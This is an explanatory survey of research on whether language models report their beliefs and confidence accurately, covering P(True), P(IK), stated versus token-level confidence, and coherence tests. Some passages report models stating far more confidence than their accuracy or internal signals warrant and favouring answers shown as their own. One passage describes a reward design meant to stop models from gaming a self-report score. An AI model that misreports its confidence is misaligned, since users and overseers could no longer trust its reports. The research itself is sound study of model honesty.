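| Any rewording changes some answers | Compare two wordings of the world-directed question |
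| Post-training attached a disclaimer to questions about belief | Compare "Yes" with "No" in the token probabilities, and test the same model before post-training |
| "No" means "I have no view" | Ask about the opposite claim, and offer "no view" as an answer |
| "Do you believe" hints that the claim is doubtful | Ask "Is it really true that p?", which gives the same hint without mentioning belief |
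| The word "believe" changes the answer, whoever the believer is | Ask "Would a well-informed person believe that p?" |
| The model misreads the question | State explicitly what the question is about |
| The model answers in character | Change or remove the system prompt |

Some of these controls have their own problems. A model that has only been pre-trained has learned no disclaimers, but it may continue "Do you believe that p?" as a conversation between two people, in which case "Yes" is an imagined human's answer. Comparing it with the post-trained model can still show whether the disclaimers came from post-training.

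Spelling out the question can make a large difference. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* reports that, in a test about users' beliefs rather than the model's own, an instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%. A similar instruction here might be "I am asking about you, not about the brain", but stressing "you" could easily lead to more disclaimers.

Changing the system prompt raises a problem that the Qwen experimenters also faced. They think it very plausible that their model treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part, which would explain its errors without showing what it believes. They propose training the model to answer as Qwen without a system prompt, then repeating the questions. If the model still gave false answers, an instruction in the prompt could not be the reason.

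*Still no lie detector for LLMs* raises a more general objection. A model can base its response on anything in the prompt, and even on what the prompt leaves out, so no wording can reveal what it "really thinks". Every control in the table adds or removes words, so it may introduce a new influence. Research on people has the same problem. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people make different choices when the same options are reworded. Some economists replied that the participants may have drawn reasonable conclusions from what the experimenters chose to mention.

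The paired questions are still useful, though the objection limits what they can establish. If "Is it really true that p?" shifts the answers as much as "Do you believe that p?" does, the shift can be explained without referring to the model's view of itself. If a mismatch remained after every control, the main candidate explanations would be insincerity and mistaken self-report, and more questions of the same kind could not distinguish between them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an argument by Herrmann and Levinstein that no single verbal report is enough to attribute a belief. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, where use depends on whether the model relies on the supposed belief when it does something other than answer questions about it.

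## P(True) and P(IK): judging an answer and judging one's own knowledge

Since 2022, researchers have been asking language models whether a particular answer is correct and whether they know the answer to a question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), introduced a measure for each. The models tested in the paper are now outdated, but later researchers still use its methods and terms.

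*P(True)* is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct. *P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is the probability a model gives that it knows the answer, before anyone has proposed one. Kadavath and colleagues call P(True) "a question about the world", because an answer's correctness is a fact outside the model, even if the model wrote the answer. They call P(IK) "a question about the model", because models differ in which questions they can answer.

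P(IK) concerns knowledge rather than belief. A model that is sure Sydney is the capital of Australia should say it believes this, but its P(IK) for "What is the capital of Australia?" should be low. P(True) is much closer to the world-directed question "Is it true?"

### Asking a model to mark its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues obtained P(True) in three steps:

1. They gave the model a question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", and drew an answer at random according to its token probabilities.
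2. They put the question and the answer into a new prompt, which asked whether the "proposed answer" was (A) true or (B) false.
3. They read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, without letting the model write anything.

P(True) is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". Hofweber and colleagues use the same ratio for credence in a claim, and here the claim is "this answer is correct". The prompt does not mention the model or its beliefs, or indicate who wrote the answer.

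In a variant, the researchers had the model answer the same question five times, then listed all five answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking it about one of them. Asked for the third president of the United States, the model might answer Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the researchers might then ask whether Monroe is correct. Unlike a single answer, the list gives the model some evidence of which answers it tends to produce.

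### Good ranking and good calibration

P(True) helps pick out correct answers if it is higher for them than for wrong ones. A model can rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, so researchers use several statistics.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives 0.5, and ranking every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1.

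*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by their probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − average probability|.

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average of (p − c)², where p is the probability the model gives that an answer is correct, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25.

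Suppose that two models each answer four questions and get two right. The figures are invented.

| | Overconfident model | Noncommittal model |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) for the two correct answers | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| P(True) for the two wrong answers | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The overconfident model ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. All four probabilities fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1 and average 0.95, although only half the answers are correct. Its Brier score is (0.01² + 0.03² + 0.93² + 0.91²) / 4, or about 0.42. The noncommittal model has perfect calibration and a better Brier score, but its probabilities do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the overconfident model, a user could accept only the answers scored above 0.95, and all of them would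 be correct.

### What helped and what hurt in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Except in one brief experiment, the models had only been pre-trained. The tasks that required written answers were trivia, arithmetic, school math problems, filling in a missing word in a passage, and writing short Python programs.

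The first experiments used multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the options were lettered and the model only had to give a letter. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out its chosen answer, because probability is then split between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, and putting a few solved examples in the prompt also helped.

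Replacing the last option with "none of the above" seriously harmed both accuracy and calibration on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not fix this. A model can choose among ordinary options just by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge that each of the others is wrong. It also has to make this kind of judgment when asked whether a single answer is true or false. The largest model handled that format well, although it was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

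Models had more trouble judging their own answers than judging options people had written. A model tends to produce answers it already rates as plausible, so it has difficulty spotting its mistakes. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 0.5 and poorly calibrated, although it still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers helped considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on math and programming problems.

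Larger models were better at evaluating their own answers on nearly every task. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This gap grew with model size, and Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them.

### P(True) in newer models

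Most people now use post-trained models. Kadavath and colleagues ran one experiment with such a model, and it looked badly miscalibrated. They largely fixed this on three tests by dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that this kind of correction could not fix.

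Later results support the concern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training. On MMLU, the calibration error of P(True) rose in all six, from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.04 to 0.32 for Gemma 3 27B. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also reports that post-training can break calibration. Before post-training, even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers.

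Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested P(True) on long answers to science and math questions. Many post-trained models gave almost every answer a P(True) near 1, whether or not it was correct. Rescaling can't fix this, because the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Müller and colleagues add that calibration error can still be low if the near-constant score happens to match the model's accuracy, as it does for the noncommittal model above.

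How well P(True) ranks correct answers above incorrect ones varies widely between models and tasks. On MMLU, *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B but only 0.58 for Llama 3 70B. On questions about tables of data, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports values of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Asking one of the three, a Gemini model, to state its confidence gave 0.81.

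Later work also casts doubt on whether larger models are better at evaluating their own answers. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared five models on three sets of questions and found that larger ones were more accurate but no better at self-evaluation. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 on every set, but the small model's P(True) ranked answers better on MMLU (0.67 against 0.62) and slightly better on medical exam questions (0.65 against 0.64). GPT-4.1's P(True) did better on questions that invite common misconceptions (0.71 against 0.57).

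Ministral may rank its own answers well in this comparison partly because its mistakes are easier to spot. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge one another's answers, and found that smaller models' answers were always easier to judge. A fairer test of self-evaluation would have both models judge the same answers.

Kapikiran and colleagues listed several of a model's own answers, added "none of the above", and treated that option's probability as a warning sign without letting the model choose it. This improved the ranking in 11 of 12 comparisons. The probability of an option can therefore be informative even when the model is too reluctant to pick it.

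### Whose answer is it?

P(True) can depend on who proposed the answer, which should not happen if it is purely a question about the world. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's turn of a conversation or in the user's. Across six open models, P(True) on MMLU averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. The difference for GPT-5.2 was 8 points.

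The experimenters placed each question's four options in the model's turn, one at a time, including options the model would not have chosen. The higher scores therefore cannot come from a memory of having worked out the answer. They depend on where the answer appears, so a chat model's P(True) partly reflects who seems to have given the answer. The 2022 models had no such cue, because nothing marked which text was theirs.

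At most one of four competing options can be correct, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. With P(True) and two kinds of stated confidence, the average total was between about 2 and 3.2 when the options appeared in the model's turn, and between about 1.4 and 2.4 when they appeared in the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, because this reduced overconfidence without further training. Reducing overconfidence is also a reason for researchers to do this when they want to know what a model takes to be true.

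### Training a model to predict whether it knows

P(IK) needs a different procedure because there is no answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from the model and checked them against the correct one. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They attached an extra output to the model, called a *value head*, which takes the activations at the last token of the question and produces a single probability. They trained the head and the rest of the model together to predict the labels. The best prediction in this example is 20/30, or about 0.67.

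The model never writes "I know". The researchers also tried training it to write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gains. So P(IK) is a learned forecast of how often the model's answers will be correct, and a model can often be correct without knowing anything. Owain Evans, first author of *Truthful AI*, gave the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", where composite means divisible by a whole number other than 1 and itself. A model that picked numbers from that range at random would be correct about three times in four.

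Later papers do not all use the term P(IK) in the same way. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) draws 20 answers to each question and calls the share of correct ones P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues call this share the "ground truth" that P(IK) is supposed to predict. Computing the share requires an answer key, so it measures the model's ability to answer the question rather than the model's own prediction of that ability.

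The researchers first trained the largest model's value head on trivia alone, then on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python programs together. Neither training set included the school math problems. To compute AUROC, they counted the model as knowing the answer to a question if more than half of its sampled answers were correct.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
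|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School math problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well but was poorly calibrated, with a far worse Brier score than after training on arithmetic too. On missing words, P(IK) was low for every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would give. The low Brier scores on school math are less impressive than they look, because the model usually failed these problems and the head could do well by predicting failure.

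P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On school math problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it. The researchers had trained the head only on questions without articles or hints, so the head had learned something more general than a list of familiar topics.

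In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found similar signals in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without retraining them. They trained simple probes on the models' activations at the end of a question. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but they were close to useless on school math problems. This matches the 2022 finding that a predictor trained on facts did not carry over well to reasoning.

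Training a probe directly on math works better, but less so when the model reasons at length before answering. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, the model's success rate on math rose from 87% to 92%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, possibly because much of the outcome is decided during long reasoning, after the probe's measurement. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so the signal may also have become harder to read.

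### Unknown to this model, or hard for everyone?

Kadavath and colleagues object to their own measure on the grounds that the value head might have learned only which questions are hard in general, and nothing particular to the model it belongs to. It could correctly predict that its model can name the capital of France but not the mayor of a small town in 1931, since the same is true of almost every model.

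To test this, the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design. Model A was pre-trained on four repetitions of a high-quality collection, and model B on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict P(IK) on trivia, then looked only at questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| | 650 questions that only A answered correctly | 826 questions that only B answered correctly |
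|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher average P(IK) to the group of questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given the higher average to the same group, whichever was easier. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but not much, since the differences are only 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B.

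A model could do even this without examining its own knowledge. The training labels came from each model's record of right and wrong answers, so the head could have learned which topics that model is weak on, as an outside observer could. The researchers therefore also trained each model to predict when the other would answer correctly. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A predicted them (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but both models predicted A's successes equally well (0.863). The researchers called the results "mixed but encouraging".

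Lugoloobi and colleagues separated the two kinds of difficulty more directly, using about 4,000 competition math problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Their probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. General difficulty is easy to read from a model's activations, as the objection suggests. However, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B's own success predicted the model's failures better than the student-based ratings did, so general difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

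Xiao and colleagues repeated the exchange of records with much larger models. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well, which weakens this evidence. A task in which the predictor also sees the answer gave a stronger result. Qwen3-8B judged its own answers better after training on the records of eight models (an AUROC of 0.87) than after training only on its own record (0.84).

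Models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, which can hide any advantage a model has in predicting its own success. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. They trained probes to predict one model's success from either its own activations or another model's. Over all questions, using the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. On trivia questions where one model was right and the other wrong, it raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 over the best alternative in all four models tested, including Qwen3-32B. There was no consistent advantage in math.

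Choosing only such questions puts the other model at a disadvantage, since any sign that it will succeed now leads it to the wrong prediction. But the same selection produced no consistent advantage in math, so it probably does not explain the whole result. The 2022 finding therefore still holds for factual questions, though the effect is small. How far it supports privileged access also depends on other evidence.

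### "Do you know the answer?"

Outside researchers cannot attach a value head to a commercial model, but they can ask it whether it knows an answer. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked three commercial models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers.

Simple agreement between the two replies is again a poor measure. For Gemini 3 Flash it was 91%, but the model answered 93% of the questions correctly and could have reached 93% by always saying that it knew. Park and colleagues instead use a measure from psychology called *d′*, which compares how often a model says "Yes" when its answer is right and when it is wrong:

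d′ = z("Yes" rate when right) − z("Yes" rate when wrong).

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that "Yes" carries no information, and a d′ of 1 is moderate. The two "Yes" rates in the table follow from figures that Park and colleagues published.

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
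|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

All three models claimed to know the answers to most of the questions they got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so least often, but it also underestimated what it knew. When it said that it did not know, it still answered correctly 82% of the time, so a user who trusted these denials would have rejected many correct answers.

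Training can improve such reports. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model and moved its weights toward the copies that scored best. A copy earned two points for a correct answer with a "Yes", none for a wrong answer with a "Yes", and one for any answer with a "No". If they had rewarded only accurate reports, a model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying "No".

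This raised the d′ of the small open model Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, above all three commercial models. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model invented facts and then trained it to report whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. Its reports about the invented facts also improved, although it had never practiced reporting on them. The training must therefore have taught it more than which trivia topics it tends to get right.

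## Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers

A yes-or-no answer about whether a model knows something does not show how sure it is, so researchers often ask for a number. A model's *stated confidence* is the confidence it reports in words or numbers, such as "95%". Researchers can also measure the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer and how often it repeats the answer when asked again, and compare these with its stated confidence. If all three came from a single degree of belief, they should at least rise and fall together.

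### Three numbers for one answer

Suppose that a researcher asks a model which city hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics, and requests a short guess and the probability that it is correct. The model replies "Helsinki" and "0.95". With invented figures, the three signals are:

- The stated confidence is 0.95, taken directly from the reply.
- The token probability comes from the tokens "Hels" and "inki", to which the model gave 0.49 and 1.00. Their product is 0.49. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, here √(0.49 × 1.00) = 0.70.
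- To measure agreement, the researcher asks the question in ten new conversations. The model writes "Helsinki" five times, "It was Helsinki" three times, and "Stockholm" and "London" once each. Eight of the ten answers name the same city, so agreement is 0.80.

The exact text "Helsinki" has a probability of only 0.49, mainly because the model sometimes words the same answer differently. *Probability Contracts* (2026) argues more generally that next-token probabilities, likelihoods of exact strings and written percentages are all called "probability", but each needs an explicit link to the event it is supposed to describe.

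The wording of the request matters too. "What is the probability that your guess is correct?" resembles P(True) and is mostly about the world, while "How confident are you?" is about the model. Experiments on stated confidence use both wordings.

### Why studies disagreed about the better signal

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found that token probability worked better for less common questions, and Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among samples worked better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that such conclusions can depend on how researchers compare the methods.

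Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gives 20 combinations. Each model wrote a short guess and its probability. Kim and Kang then measured the token probability of the same answer after different preceding texts, keeping the stated confidence and the verdict on the answer fixed. In one condition the preceding text was the bare question, and in another it was the original prompt, which asked for the shortest possible guess and its probability.

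| Average over 20 combinations | Bare question | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probability does in the first column, and worse in the second. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes with clear statistical support. Comparing the signals by calibration error also gave 8 reversals. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

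Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.549 to 0.722 even without a request for confidence. This is probably because a chat model given only a question tends to begin a full sentence, so the probability of "Helsinki" as the first word depends heavily on style.

Results on calibration also depend on how hard the questions are. A model's token probability was usually better calibrated under the original prompt than after the bare question when the model answered more than half of the questions correctly, but never when it answered fewer than half correctly. Tian and Ni could therefore reach different conclusions without either team making a mistake. This is only a possible explanation, because Kim and Kang did not rerun the earlier experiments. It explains Xiong's result less well, because Kim and Kang did not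 vary how they measured agreement among samples. Different models, questions and measures could also account for that disagreement.

Stated confidence can also change with the wording of an answer. In another test, Kim and Kang supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability. Replacing a correct alternative name with the standard name raised stated confidence by 11 percentage points. Correct answers received only 6 points more than plausible wrong answers that other models had given.

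When a model had answered a question wrongly, it stated 4 points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related preference for answers that appeared in the model's turn of a conversation, but here nothing indicated who had written each answer. The model may have been more confident in its own answer because it fitted what the model already took to be true. If so, its stated confidence reflected its belief, even though the belief was false.

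### How far stated confidence exceeds accuracy

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their five main models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question. Stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token probability for the same answers. Stated confidence was still higher than accuracy and token probability when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

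These large gaps appeared only on MMLU-Pro. On four easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse. The comparison also depends on whether researchers divide the probability of the chosen option by the combined probability of all valid options. In the most extreme case, this reduced the calibration error of a model's token probability from 0.891 to 0.066.

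More capable models usually do better, though not always. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) describes a very hard task in which models had to name the author of a text and state their confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | +3.0 |
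| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | +6.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | +7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | +38 |

A model can therefore have low accuracy without being overconfident. But a capable model can be overconfident on other questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was presented cleanly, and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

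ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. A random guesser who always states 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, including the recent but small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Some questions were nearly impossible to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The best-calibrated models were modestly underconfident on these.

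These figures for larger models all compare stated confidence with accuracy. Comparing stated confidence with token probability is harder because many companies hide the probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 provide them only in some configurations. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether the 25-to-60-point gap also exists in the most capable models.

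A model that states more confidence than its accuracy warrants may still be reporting its belief correctly, because the belief itself may be false. To show that the model is misreporting, researchers need evidence that its internal state is less certain than the confidence it states.

### An internal signal that the stated number loses

Some of this evidence comes from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested the small model Gemma 3 4B. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of trivia answers but got only 57.2% right. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of its probabilities over the first token reached 0.701, and probes on its activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on where Cacioli placed them. The activations therefore held information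 about correctness that hardly affected the stated confidence.

Cacioli then tried to train the model to report it. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a confidence target for each question based on how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned experiment failed because it used only questions the model usually got right, which left almost no examples of low confidence. When he included the other questions, AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. Training on the same targets in random order gave 0.501, so practice with the format alone does not explain the improvement.

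The second experiment was not part of the original plan, and it reduced the model's accuracy on trivia by 7.5 points. As with P(IK), making the targets required an answer key, so the model may have learned which kinds of question it fails rather than how to report a signal it already had. The probes have a similar limitation because training them requires examples of correct and incorrect answers. They show that the model contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it as a measure of confidence.

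Two other studies suggest where the loss occurs. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers blocked the flow of information between positions in the text in Gemma 3 27B and two other models. They found that the model gathers information from the answer's tokens, stores a result just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a number. The stored result explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probability did not. According to Cacioli, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions in a model's activations for calibration and for stated confidence are at right angles, so moving the activations along one has no direct effect on the other. A model can therefore base its stated number on a real evaluation of the answer and still leave out most of what its activations contain about correctness.

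### Does confidence affect what a model does?

If an internal signal is a degree of belief, it should influence choices as well as reports. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by giving models a choice between answering a question and declining to answer.

Researchers first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to improve calibration. In a separate step, they showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. The probability recorded in the first step predicted whether it would decline far better than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily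 relevant information could be found.

To test whether confidence affects how often Gemma 3 27B declines to answer, the researchers changed the model's activations. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference while the model processed new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. The model declined 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% under the strongest intervention toward low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest intervention toward high confidence.

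The size of this effect is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers defined high confidence as a large difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The intervention may have directly changed how likely the model was to decline, as well as its confidence in the answer. Their finding that shifts in confidence explained 67% of the effect has the same weakness, because that measure of confidence also included the probability of declining.

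The predictions from the earlier rounds avoid this problem, since the models could not yet decline when the researchers measured confidence. Stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models analyzed, it still helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and Gemma's activations just before the answer helped predict each measure even after accounting for the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures part of a richer internal state.

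### Repeating an answer and endorsing it

Frequent repetition is also only partial evidence of belief. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) used questions with more than one correct answer and found that models answered consistently across contexts 67% to 82% of the time. Even very consistent models usually gave substantial probability to other answers, and they judged their own consistency poorly. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence in a single answer is too narrow a test, and checks whether a model's answers about related facts fit with it. A model that always names Helsinki as the host city of the 1952 Olympics, but says those Games were held in Sweden, may have learned only a phrase.

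Researchers can also check whether a model endorses its own answer, as they do with P(True). They call the model a *generator* when it produces answers and a *validator* when it judges them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines the two as consistent with a set of beliefs about which answers are valid if the validator accepts all of those answers and no others, and the generator produces only those answers. The probability that the generator produces an answer does not have to match the probability that the validator accepts it. For example, a model asked to name a prime number below 10 might produce 2, 3, 5 and 7 with a probability of 0.25 each, but it should accept each with a probability near 1.

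*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes 3,951 such checks on ten models. In one, a Gemini 2.5 model wrote an example about a six-yard line and listed the example's attributes, then denied that the example had all of them. Consistency varied by model and by type of test. Some formats produce more agreement by chance than others, so the researchers corrected for chance before comparing formats.

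When a model rejects its own earlier answer, the two responses conflict, but the rejection doesn't show which one expresses a belief. The model may have produced the first answer carelessly, or it may have misjudged a good answer. Acceptance is also weak evidence of belief, because models tend to favor their own answers.

### A claim and its negation

A model's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this with 160 passages, each fitting exactly one of three labels. It asked a pair of questions about each label, such as "Is it true that the label is entailment?" and "Is it true that the label is not entailment?", for a total of 480 pairs.

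For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the token probabilities of "Yes" for a claim and its negation had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, while the sum of the stated probabilities differed by 0.122. The token probabilities favored "No" for both the claim and its negation in 196 pairs. For "entailment", the average token probability of "Yes" was 0.11 for the claim and only 0.42 for the negation. The stated probabilities erred more often in the opposite direction, favoring both the claim and its negation in 47 pairs and rejecting both in 10.

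The two measures err in opposite directions, so at least part of the problem comes from how researchers obtain the probability. Neither measure is enough to conclude that the model has no belief about the passage. Other models come much closer to coherence. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, missed by 0.064, and Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-5 passed the test almost perfectly.

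However, passing is only weak evidence of coherent belief. A model that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would pass perfectly, but its probabilities for three options would add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Jev had a milder form of this problem, as its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

### What noise alone would produce

A model can have a single stable credence in a claim and still give somewhat inconsistent answers. Suppose its credences in a claim and its negation are 0.7 and 0.3, and each number it reports contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum of the two reported numbers will differ from 1 by about 0.06 on average. Over many repetitions the errors cancel out, so averaging the answers recovers 0.7 and 0.3.

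Qwen3.8-27B doesn't fit this description. Li and colleagues observed an average error of 0.293 in its token probabilities, and estimated from repeated questions that random variation would produce an average error of only 0.006. The errors were also mostly in one direction, so they would not cancel out. But the researchers did not reword the questions when repeating them, so some of the error may come from sensitivity to wording.

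A bias can also come from the way a system turns evidence into a number. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found systematic errors in GPT-4 and three other models and compared them with a theory of human judgment. On this theory, a person draws N imagined cases from an underlying coherent probability θ and combines them with a prior that pulls the estimate toward 0.5:

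average judgment = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β).

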